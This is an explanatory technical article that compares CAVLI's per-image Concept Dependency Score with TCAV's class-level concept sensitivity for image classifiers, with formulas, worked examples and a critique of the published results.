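# Testing whether a per-image concept dependence score agrees with TCAV, a dataset-level measure of concept sensitivity

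## Concept scores for one image and for a whole class

An image classifier turns pixels into a label through many layers of arithmetic, and people can make little sense of the numbers in between. Concept-based explanation methods describe the classifier's behaviour using properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "grassy". Some of these methods score a single prediction, for example by measuring how much the label "zebra" on one photograph depended on stripes. Others score a whole class, for example by measuring how sensitive the classifier is to stripes across zebra photographs. The best-known class-level method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

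If we average a per-image score for stripes over a hundred zebra photographs, should the result match the class-level score for stripes? Shukla, Bharati and Turk (2023) proposed a per-image Concept Dependency Score in *CAVLI* and offered such a match with TCAV as evidence that the score works.

If stripes matter to the classifier's zebra predictions in general, they should matter in many individual ones, so there is some reason to expect per-image and class-level scores to match. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, also see a practical benefit in comparable scores, which show an analyst how one example differs from the average of its class. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features that are very important globally may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa. Whether per-image scores averaged over a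 class should match the class-level score depends on what each score measures and what counts as a match.

### From images to a concept direction

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

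Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The first, f, maps an image x to its activations f(x) at that layer. The second, h, maps those activations to the logits, where h_k is the logit for class k, such as zebra. A layer can have many activations; Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, count 100,352 after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

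None of those numbers is labeled "striped", so Kim and colleagues define a concept by example. The analyst gathers a set of images that show the concept (striped fabrics, walls and animals) and a second set of random images. The network need not have a class called "striped". The sets can be small. For the dumbbell class, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.

The analyst then runs both sets through f and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign:

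v · f(x) + b > 0 → concept; otherwise → random

Here v is the list of weights and b is a constant. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary between the two groups, which is a line if there are two activations and a hyperplane if there are more. The vector v is normal (perpendicular) to this boundary and points towards the concept images. The concept activation vector (CAV) is v scaled to length one.

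*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy. If the accuracy is low, researchers usually conclude that the network has not learned the concept at that layer, and the direction v then means little. The vector's label can also be misleading. The same paper notes that a CAV trained on striped images may encode both "striped" and "red", though the analyst would still call it "striped".

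Kim and colleagues find v by training a classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead take the direction from the average activations of all the images to the average activations of the concept images, which is about 46 times faster on average and leads to similar conclusions. Both methods give one direction per concept and layer, which is used for every image in the class.

### Conceptual sensitivity

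A CAV shows where a concept lies in the activations. It does not yet show whether the classifier makes any use of it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, keep these two matters apart: the accuracy of the linear classifier bears on whether the network encodes the concept, while conceptual sensitivity bears on whether the prediction uses it. For one image x, one class k and one CAV v, the conceptual sensitivity is

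CS(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k(f(x)) lists how fast the class logit changes as each activation increases from its value for this image. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of v and adding the products gives the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move in the concept's direction.

For example, suppose there are two activations, the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then CS = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a step of length 0.01 along v raises the zebra logit by about 0.0036. If CS were negative, the same step would lower the logit.

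Conceptual sensitivity is already a score for one image, but Schrouff and colleagues give two reasons why it is not enough. First, it has no known scale, so nobody can say in advance whether 0.36 is large. Second, it is a local slope, which does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision. The same slope could go with a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

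### The TCAV score

TCAV avoids the problem of scale by keeping only the sign. The score for a class is the fraction of its images with positive conceptual sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of class-k images with CS(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class-k images)

If ten zebra photographs have sensitivities to "striped" of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 and −3.5, the TCAV score is 0.8, because eight of the ten values are positive. In those eight photographs, a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The score does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision, or that 80% of the photographs show stripes.

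The average of the ten sensitivities is 0.22. If the last value changes from −3.5 to −9.5, the average falls to −0.38, while the TCAV score stays at 0.8. Kim and colleagues knew that their score ignores magnitudes, and they remarked that a different metric could take them into account. The first obstacle to comparing TCAV with an average of per-image scores is that TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity, while the average also depends on its size. A few extreme images can therefore make the two measures disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

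Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, interpret a score near 1 as the concept pushing predictions towards the class, a score near 0 as a strong push away from it, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a classifier wholly indifferent to a concept would also score 0, because an image with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive".

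### Testing a TCAV score for significance

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV. A linear classifier trained to separate two sets of random photographs gives a direction whose TCAV score may be high. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random images as negative examples. A real concept should give consistent scores across these runs. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the distance between the mean score and a reference value of 0.5 with the spread of the scores across runs. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which here halves the p-value a concept needs to pass.

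In one of their networks, the concept "dotted" had an oddly high TCAV score for zebras at an intermediate layer, but it failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

The published code instead compares the concept's scores with the scores of CAVs trained on random images. Schrouff and colleagues noticed this and, after consulting TCAV's developers, followed the code. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, runs a two-sample t-test between the two groups of scores, with a default threshold of 0.05. This test and a test against 0.5 can give different results. Suppose that at some layer, random directions and "grass" both score 0.6 on average for zebras. Grass may look significant when compared with 0.5, but it has no effect relative to the random directions.

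The random comparison is better because it measures the neutral point instead of assuming it, and careful users now make this comparison. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, build random CAVs from pairs of random image sets, and require p < 0.01 in Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. In their experience, the average random score is often very close to 0.5, so the choice of procedure often makes little difference. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), a study of skin-cancer classifiers, reports each concept's mean score minus the mean random score, so that zero means "no different from a random direction".

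Significance depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 over 500 runs is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5 and passes the test, but the same mean over 20 runs is less than one standard error above 0.5 and fails. For a concept that fails, the plotting function draws a bar of height 0.01 and marks it with an asterisk, so anyone who copies the bar heights into a correlation will enter 0.01 for a concept whose TCAV score may have been 0.55.

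### LIME and superpixels

TCAV does not show where in a photograph the evidence lies. Per-image methods often start by locating that evidence. CAVLI builds on one such method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME only needs to query the classifier, without access to its activations or gradients.

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a zebra photograph, these might be pieces of flank, head, grass and sky. LIME then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. If the output for "zebra" drops sharply whenever the flank is grey but barely changes when the sky is, the flank evidently matters more to the classifier.

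To turn this into numbers, LIME fits a linear surrogate, a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the superpixels present in each copy:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_r z_r

Each z is 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is grey, and r is the number of superpixels. Copies that more closely resemble the original count more in the fit. The weights w are the explanation, and a large positive weight means that the superpixel supports the label.

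The surrogate holds only near the image it was fitted to, and the weights for one zebra photograph do not carry over to the next, which has different patches in different places. The weights also do not show which concept mattered. A heavy weight on the flank could reflect the stripes, the animal's outline or its colour. The method cannot capture some concepts at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is everywhere in the image, so no pattern of visible and hidden patches can explain the label.

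### Three meanings of "agree"

Researchers who compare explanations have found that one number for agreement is not enough. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) proposes six measures, including one for whether two explanations rank features in the same order and another for whether they give them the same sign. These measures compare features, such as image patches, but a per-image score and TCAV have to be compared on concepts. For these two scores, "agree" can mean that they rank the concepts alike, that they lead to the same conclusion about each concept, or that they have the same value.

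These can differ, as some invented numbers for the class "zebra" illustrate. Scores A and B are hypothetical per-image scores, averaged over the same photographs. The neutral value is 0 for both scores and 0.5 for TCAV, and the noise is small enough to ignore.

| Concept | TCAV score | Average of score A | Average of score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Horse | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
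| Grass | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Indoor | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

Score A ranks the four concepts in the same order as TCAV, and its correlation with TCAV is 0.99. However, grass and indoor scenes both favour "zebra" under score A, while under TCAV grass makes no difference and indoor scenes count against it. Score B matches TCAV on whether each of the four concepts favours "zebra", counts against it or makes no difference, but it ranks horse above stripes.

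A correlation across concepts, the kind of evidence that Shukla and colleagues had in mind, stays the same if a constant is added to every score from one measure. It therefore cannot show whether two measures lead to the same conclusion about whether a classifier relies on a concept. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) treats strong association as necessary but not sufficient for agreement, since two examiners' marks can correlate perfectly even if one examiner always gives five marks more. The ranking may be enough for an analyst deciding which concept to investigate first, but an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on skin tone needs a neutral point and a significance test for each score.

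Requiring the two scores to be equal is the strictest test of agreement, and it makes little sense for raw scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that assign weights to input features, argues that disagreement is informative only when methods measure the same quantity, and that agreement would be strange when they don't. A TCAV score is a share of images, while an average conceptual sensitivity is a change in the logit per unit of movement in the activations, so it would be a coincidence if both came to 0.8. An analyst can put a signed per-image score on TCAV's scale by taking the share of images on which it is positive, but this discards the size of each score, which is much of the reason for scoring images individually.

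## The Concept Dependency Score and its published comparison with TCAV

The Concept Dependency Score (CDS) is a signed score for how much a classifier's label for a single image depends on a concept. Shukla and colleagues reason that if the parts of a photograph that a classifier associates with grassland are also the parts that lead it to answer "buffalo", then the label depends heavily on grassland. Their method, CAVLI, uses the concept direction from TCAV and the masked copies of the image from LIME to measure how closely the two sets of regions coincide.

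### The nine steps

For one image x, one class and one concept, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train a CAV, v, for the concept at a chosen layer.
2. Cut the image into r superpixels.
3. Make n copies of the image, masking a random selection of superpixels in each.
4. Compute the conceptual sensitivity of every copy.
5. Fit a surrogate that predicts a copy's conceptual sensitivity from the superpixels visible in it. Call its weights α₁, …, α_r.
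6. Record the classifier's output for the class on every copy.
7. Fit another surrogate that predicts this output from the visible superpixels. Call its weights β₁, …, β_r.
8. Compute the Pearson correlation between the α weights and the β weights. This is the overlap coefficient, γ.
9. Multiply γ by the conceptual sensitivity of the original, unmasked image.

The last two steps in symbols, with ᾱ and β̄ for the average weights, are

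γ = Σ(α_j − ᾱ)(β_j − β̄) ÷ √[Σ(α_j − ᾱ)² × Σ(β_j − β̄)²]

CDS(x) = γ × CS(x)

Steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 are ordinary LIME. Steps 4 and 5 apply the same masking procedure to conceptual sensitivity instead of the class output. Unlike LIME, CAVLI therefore needs the network's gradients.

Shukla and colleagues cut their images with the SLIC superpixel algorithm, but they leave out some details needed to reproduce the score: the number of superpixels, the number of copies, and what replaces a hidden superpixel. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on CAVLI, mentions both blurring and masking.

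*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard LIME software's defaults for most of this. The software makes 1,000 copies of the image, hides each superpixel with probability one half, and fills each hidden one with its own average colour. By default, a copy with half its superpixels hidden gets about half the weight of an intact copy in the fit.

The choice of fill can change the weights considerably. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important superpixel may get a weight near zero if its replacement looks much like the original. Filling a striped flank with its average colour removes the stripes, but a light blur may leave them visible. A plain blue sky hardly changes with either fill.

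### A worked example

Suppose a zebra photograph has only four superpixels (flank, head, grass and sky) and the concept is "striped". All the numbers here are invented.

If there are many copies and they all count equally, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for a LIME weight reduces to the average output over copies that show the superpixel minus the average over copies that hide it. If the zebra probability averages 0.75 with the flank visible and 0.25 with it hidden, the flank's β is 0.5. If the conceptual sensitivity averages 0.5 with the flank visible and 0.1 with it hidden, the flank's α is 0.4. The other three superpixels get their weights in the same way.

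| Superpixel | α (effect on sensitivity) | β (effect on zebra output) | α − ᾱ | β − β̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Head | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Sky | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

The average α is 0.1 and the average β is 0.2. The products add up to 0.16, and the squared differences add up to 0.20 for each set of weights, so γ = 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8. If the conceptual sensitivity of the whole photograph is 0.5, the CDS is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

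A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the weights. If every α were a hundred times smaller, masking would hardly affect the sensitivity, but γ would still be 0.8. The size of the CDS therefore comes largely from CS(x), which has no fixed scale, so a CDS of 0.40 may not mean the same thing in two different networks.

The multiplication also hides the signs of the two factors. If a photograph has γ = −0.8 and a conceptual sensitivity of −0.5, its CDS is +0.40, the same as in the example, although a step towards "striped" would now lower the zebra logit. A positive CDS can thus mean either that the concept favours the class and the two sets of weights align, or that neither is true.

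### What the α weights measure

Shukla and colleagues take a high α as a sign that the model relates the concept closely to that region. They display the α weights as a "concept heatmap" and describe conceptual sensitivity as the similarity between the activations and the concept. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) similarly describe CAVLI as using CAVs to assess how similar superpixels are to a concept.

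Conceptual sensitivity is a slope of the class logit, and an image with no stripes can have a steep slope. The α weights therefore show which superpixels raise or lower that slope when visible, not where the stripes are. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures by their resemblance to a concept using a different quantity, the cosine similarity between a picture's activations and the CAV, which involves no class or gradient.

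The difference can reverse the result. In the worked example, showing the flank increased the sensitivity to stripes. But if the classifier gives "zebra" a probability near 1 from the flank alone, extra stripes would add little. Schrouff and colleagues warn of this effect, called saturation, in their discussion of conceptual sensitivity. The average sensitivity might then be 0.1 with the flank visible and 0.5 with it hidden, which gives the flank an α of −0.4. If all the other weights stay the same, γ falls from 0.8 to −0.4. The sensitivity of the whole photograph is now 0.1, so the CDS is −0.04. The flank contains the stripes and is still the region that matters most to the zebra output, but the heatmap would mark it as the region least associated with stripes.

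An analyst can also map a concept without reference to any class. The method in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020) is designed to locate the regions that drive the output of the linear concept classifier, whose weights form the CAV. De Santis and colleagues work directly from the activations, which in a convolutional network form a stack of grids, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. They multiply each grid by the matching entry of a CAV, add the grids together and keep the positive values. The resulting map for "striped" is the same whether the class is zebra or horse.

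CAVLI could be changed to record the concept classifier's score, v · f(x) + b, for each masked copy in step 4. The α weights would then show which superpixels make the network's activations more like those for the concept examples. The map would still depend on how well the CAV represents the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that CAVs for "car" often responded to the lower parts of cars, including wheels and pieces of road.

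Because the published CDS uses sensitivity, a high γ means that the superpixels that raise the class output also tend to raise that output's sensitivity to the concept. A high γ may often accompany reliance on the concept, but the argument about overlapping regions does not establish that it does.

### The published test

Shukla and colleagues tested the score on zebra and basketball, two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Schrouff and colleagues had also used these classes. They used three networks in the test, GoogleNet, ResNet-50 and one that Shukla and colleagues call "InceptionNet". GoogleNet is itself the first Inception network, so "InceptionNet" presumably refers to a later version, such as the Inception V3 that Kim and colleagues studied.

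The published comparison covers four concepts per class. It uses 100 images per set and places the average CDS next to the TCAV score for the same concept and network. Both are computed at the penultimate layer. If only a linear step follows that layer, the logit's sensitivity to a concept is the same for every image, as Aslam, Chattha and colleagues proved in *E-TCAV* (2026).

Their hypothesis was that a correlation between the mean CDS and a global method such as TCAV would indicate that the CDS accurately captures how the model's decisions depend on concepts. These are the results for zebra:

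| Concept | GoogleNet CDS | GoogleNet TCAV | ResNet CDS | ResNet TCAV | InceptionNet CDS | InceptionNet TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Grassland | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Indoor | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Horse | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

And for basketball:

| Concept | GoogleNet CDS | GoogleNet TCAV | ResNet CDS | ResNet TCAV | InceptionNet CDS | InceptionNet TCAV |
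|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Jersey | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Female | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Race | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Shukla and colleagues conclude from the zebra results that the TCAV scores followed a similar trend and that "on average, the CDS scores resemble the TCAV score". Their hypothesis is about a correlation, but they do not report a correlation coefficient. The 24 pairs are enough to compute one, and it is positive for each class in each network. They also do not report how much either score varied, or what either score would be for a random direction.

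The two measures' rankings partly agree. For zebra, both rank stripes and grassland above indoor and horse in all three networks. For basketball, they rank the four concepts identically in GoogleNet, and in InceptionNet the only difference is that TCAV ties jersey and female for last. They agree less often on the top concept. For zebra, TCAV ranks stripes first in every network, but the CDS does so only in InceptionNet. For basketball in ResNet, the top concept is ball under the CDS and race under TCAV.

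The two measures agree less well on whether a concept favours the class. If 0 is neutral for the CDS and 0.5 is neutral for TCAV, they agree in 16 of the 24 pairs. In the other eight, the mean CDS is positive while the TCAV score is below 0.5. Some of these disagreements are small enough that noise could explain them, such as race in GoogleNet, which has a TCAV score of 0.46.

The disagreement on "indoor" in GoogleNet is harder to dismiss. A TCAV score of 0.12 means that about 88% of the zebra images had no positive sensitivity to the concept, yet the mean CDS is 0.13. If both scores came from the same images and CAVs, either a few images with large positive scores outweighed the rest, or γ was negative in many of the images with negative sensitivity, which made their CDS positive. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

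### Where the text and the tables conflict

Discussing the zebra results, Shukla and colleagues write that GoogleNet and ResNet had the highest mean CDS for stripes, while InceptionNet associated the class more strongly with grassland. Their table shows the opposite, with mean CDS higher for grassland than for stripes in GoogleNet (0.26 against 0.17) and ResNet (0.26 against 0.23), and higher for stripes in InceptionNet (0.45 against 0.21).

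Swapping the CDS values for stripes and grassland would make the table match the text for all three networks, so a mislabelled column is one possible explanation. The table may also be correct and the authors may have misread it. In the table as printed, CDS and TCAV agree on the top zebra concept in one of the three networks. If only the CDS values were swapped, they would agree in two.

Shukla and colleagues also write that "indoor" had the lowest mean CDS in GoogleNet and ResNet. But in the table, "horse" is lowest for GoogleNet, at 0.02, and "indoor" and "horse" tie for lowest for ResNet, at 0.11.

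The concepts listed in the text do not match those in the table either. The authors say there are four for the zebra class but name five: stripes, zigzagged, dotted, horse and grasslands. The table omits zigzagged and dotted and adds indoor. The two missing concepts would have made a useful test, because Schrouff and colleagues had found very low TCAV scores for both on another network, 0.0002 for zigzagged and 0.176 for dotted. They also scored both concepts with Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), their own per-image score, which adds up sensitivity along a path from a neutral baseline to the image. The ICS values for both overlapped with those from CAVs trained on shuffled labels. A mean CDS for zigzagged or dotted would have shown whether the new score agrees with TCAV's strong negative result or with ICS's finding of little or no effect.

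For basketball, the authors describe higher scores for jersey and ball and a lower score for female. This holds for GoogleNet. In InceptionNet, however, jersey has the lowest mean CDS of the four concepts, at 0.05, and race scores higher than jersey in both ResNet and InceptionNet. Averaged over the three networks, jersey and race both score 0.21.

Shukla and colleagues trained their race CAV on images of African American faces. They write that their results further confirm a correlation between basketball decisions and race, an earlier finding they attribute to Schrouff and colleagues. That earlier result was mixed, since the TCAV scores were 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender, but the ICS values for both concepts were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues added that the ICS result did not prove the network was free of bias.

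The new TCAV scores for race are also lower, at 0.46, 0.73 and 0.57. However, the networks differ, and Schrouff and colleagues defined the concept by contrasting darker with lighter skin. The mean CDS for race is positive in all three networks, between 0.18 and 0.24. Without the scores of random directions for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether these means are higher than chance would produce.

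### The smile classifier

Another experiment used a smile classifier that was deliberately biased. Its training images came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "male", and were selected so that women were more often smiling and men more often not. The CDS was then averaged over four groups of test images. The paper does not name the concept, but it was presumably gender.

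Smiling women had the highest average, 0.013, followed by women who were not smiling (0.007), men who were not smiling (0.005) and smiling men (0.004). Shukla and colleagues consider this order consistent with the bias in the data.

It is weak evidence, because the experiment has no comparison classifier trained on balanced data. Smiling women might have scored highest with that classifier too, for instance because the network's sensitivity is larger on their photographs. The two averages for men differ by only 0.001, and the authors give neither the spread of the scores nor the number of images in each group. They also report no TCAV scores for this classifier, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the two measures agree.

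Two years later, Shukla reprinted the algorithm, both ImageNet tables and the four CelebA averages in the thesis, with the same conflicts between text and tables. The buffalo in the original illustration is a cow in the thesis. Shukla also added a passage on limitations, acknowledging that overlap between regions shows association, not causation. The thesis has no new CDS measurements, so the published comparison with TCAV is still based on the same 24 pairs.

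## Turning per-image scores into one number for the class

To compare a per-image score with TCAV, an analyst must first combine the scores of many images into one number. Different ways of combining the same scores can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Three summaries

Suppose four zebra photographs have conceptual sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9 to some concept.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | Value for "no effect" |
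|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction positive (TCAV) | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Signed mean | (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9) ÷ 4 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 | 0.30 | 0, if every sensitivity is 0 |

The concept favours "zebra" according to TCAV but counts against it according to the signed mean. They can disagree because TCAV measures how often a small step towards the concept raises the logit, while the signed mean measures how much such a step changes the logit on average. The mean of absolute values measures the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

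The signed mean can hide strong effects because positive and negative scores cancel. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, note that the values −1, 1, 0 and 0 have the same mean as four zeros. They were combining attribution maps within a network, but scores can cancel across images too. If a concept strongly raises the logit on half the photographs and strongly lowers it on the other half, the signed mean may be zero and the TCAV score 0.5, as if the concept were irrelevant.

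Averaging absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also prevents noise from cancelling. A random direction will therefore almost always have a mean absolute sensitivity above zero, so this summary has no usable neutral point until the analyst has measured some random directions. TCAV's neutral point of 0.5 is only nominal and needs the same check.

One solution is to use two summaries. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) ranks the inputs of a time-series classifier twice. The first ranking uses the absolute value of the signed mean, which plays down inputs whose effect changes sign. The second uses the mean of absolute values, which picks out the most active inputs. Only inputs that both rankings select are kept. For the four photographs, these two numbers are 0.15 and 0.30. They would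 be equal if all the sensitivities had the same sign, so the gap shows that the signs are mixed.

Error also affects the summaries differently. If a slightly different CAV lowered all four sensitivities by 0.15, the signed mean would move from −0.15 to −0.30 and the mean of absolute values would stay at 0.30, but the TCAV score would drop from 0.75 to 0. Schnoor and colleagues trace this instability to TCAV counting each image as either 0 or 1, and they replace that with a gradual count in which a sensitivity near zero adds about half.

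### What the mean CDS contains

Shukla and colleagues use the signed mean, but they apply it to the CDS, which is a product of two quantities. The mean of a product is not the product of the means. For any set of images,

mean CDS = mean γ × mean CS + cov(γ, CS)

The covariance, cov(γ, CS), is the average of (γ − mean γ) × (CS − mean CS). Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives mean(γ × CS) − mean γ × mean CS, which rearranges to the formula.

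Mean γ measures how well, on average, the superpixels that raise the class output match those that raise the sensitivity. Mean CS, the part most closely related to TCAV, is the average slope of the logit in the concept's direction. The covariance is positive if images with a higher γ also tend to have a higher sensitivity, and it can be large even if both means are zero.

Here are three invented concepts, each scored on four images:

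| Concept | γ on the four images | CS on the four images | Mean γ × mean CS | Covariance | Mean CDS | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.7, −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

All three have the same mean CDS, but their TCAV scores range from 0 to 1. A concept with a mean CDS of 0.35 could always favour the class, always count against it, or do each for half the images.

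Publishing the parts separately would help explain odd results such as "indoor" in GoogleNet, where the mean CDS is 0.13 despite a very low TCAV score. If mean γ and mean CS were both negative, their product could account for the whole 0.13. If mean CS were negative and mean γ positive, the product would be negative, and the covariance would have to be more than 0.13.

### Reversing the concept

Concept C in the table is concept A with every sign reversed. A concept and its reversal have the same CDS for any image and any network. Shukla and colleagues do not mention this property, but it follows directly from their algorithm, as the derivation below shows.

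Replace v with −v, which points from "striped" towards "not striped", and keep the same masked copies.

1. The conceptual sensitivity of every copy changes sign, because ∇h_k · (−v) = −(∇h_k · v).
2. The α weights change sign. In standard LIME, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, the surrogate is a weighted ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. Its weights are linear in the values being fitted, so negating all the values negates all the weights.
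3. The β weights stay the same, because they come from the class output, which does not involve v.
4. The overlap coefficient changes sign, because the correlation between −α and β is −γ.
5. The sensitivity of the original image also changes sign, so the new CDS is (−γ) × (−CS) = γ × CS, the same as before.

For example, 0.6 × 0.5 and −0.6 × −0.5 both give 0.30. If the reversed run draws fresh masked copies, the two scores will differ slightly, but only because of sampling noise.

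In TCAV, each image's sensitivity changes sign, so a score of T becomes 1 − T, provided no sensitivity is exactly zero. The published ResNet-50 TCAV score for stripes would go from 0.87 to 0.13, while the mean CDS would stay at 0.23.

This has an awkward consequence for any test based on correlation. Take any list of concepts and add the reversal of each one. Every mean CDS, c, now appears twice, once with T and once with 1 − T. The average TCAV score is 0.5, and each pair contributes

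(c − c̄)(T − 0.5) + (c − c̄)(0.5 − T) = 0

to the top of the correlation formula, where c̄ is the average of the mean CDS values. As long as both scores vary, their correlation is exactly zero. A rank correlation would be zero as well.

An analyst usually tests only one end of each concept, such as "striped" or "not striped", and the correlation between mean CDS and TCAV depends on which. Across the four zebra concepts in ResNet-50, the published values have a correlation of 0.96. If Shukla and colleagues had tested "not striped" and "not grassland" instead, using the reversed CAVs, the same network and photographs would have given −0.96. Four points are too few to support either figure.

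The problem also affects ordinary concepts that count against a class. Suppose the flank has the largest influence on both the zebra output and the sensitivity, and showing it makes the sensitivity strongly negative. The flank then gets a large negative α and a large positive β, so γ is likely to be negative. The sensitivity of the whole photograph is probably negative too, which makes the CDS positive. This may partly explain why 21 of the 24 published mean CDS values are positive, although only 13 of the 24 TCAV scores are above 0.5.

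### Male and female, dark and light

This reversal arises in practice with concepts that come in natural pairs, such as "female" and "male". Kim and colleagues suggest comparing related concepts with a relative CAV, which is trained to separate examples of one concept from examples of the other instead of from random images. The relative CAV for "female" against "male" is the exact reverse of the one for "male" against "female", so the two concepts have the same CDS on every photograph, while their TCAV scores add up to 1.

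Shukla and colleagues do not say which images they contrasted with their "female" examples for the basketball class. If they used images of men, we can work out InceptionNet's scores for "male" from the table. The TCAV score would be 0.69, compared with 0.31 for "female", and the mean CDS would be 0.09 for both. The TCAV scores would suggest that the network associates basketball with men, while the mean CDS could suggest at most that gender matters.

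The same goes for the biased smile classifier, if its concept was gender and its CAV contrasted women with men. Smiling women had the highest average CDS, and they would have had the same average with a CAV for "male". The result therefore cannot show that looking female pushed the classifier towards "smiling", the bias built into the training data.

If the analyst trains "male" and "female" separately, each against random photographs, the two CAVs will not be exact opposites. For example, both may partly encode "person". The closer the cosine similarity between the CAVs is to −1, the closer the two concepts' CDS values will be.

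The first of two simple remedies is to remove the direction from TCAV as well. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the distance |TCAV − 0.5|, which is 0.37 for TCAV scores of both 0.87 and 0.13. This distance is a fairer match for a score that ignores reversal, but it can change the ranking considerably. In GoogleNet, "indoor" would become the strongest of the four zebra concepts, at 0.38, ahead of stripes at 0.28.

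The other remedy gives the CDS a direction by using |γ| × CS, which changes sign when v does. Its means for concepts A, B and C are 0.35, 0 and −0.35, consistent with their TCAV scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. However, a strong mismatch between the two sets of weights now counts as much as a strong match, which departs from the original idea of overlapping regions. An auditor could use the distance to find out whether gender matters at all, but would need a score with a direction to find out which gender the classifier favours.

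### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Other researchers have designed per-image scores with averaging in mind. Schrouff and colleagues based ICS on integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. For an image x,

ICS(x) = [(f(x) − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇p_k(a′ + t(f(x) − a′)) · v dt

Here a′ is the baseline, a set of activations that stands for "no information", and p_k is the predicted probability of the class. The first factor is how far the image lies from the baseline in the concept's direction. The integral is the average slope of the probability in that direction, taken along the straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the image (t = 1). Averaging over the whole line reduces the problem of saturation, because it also counts any steeper slopes nearer the baseline.

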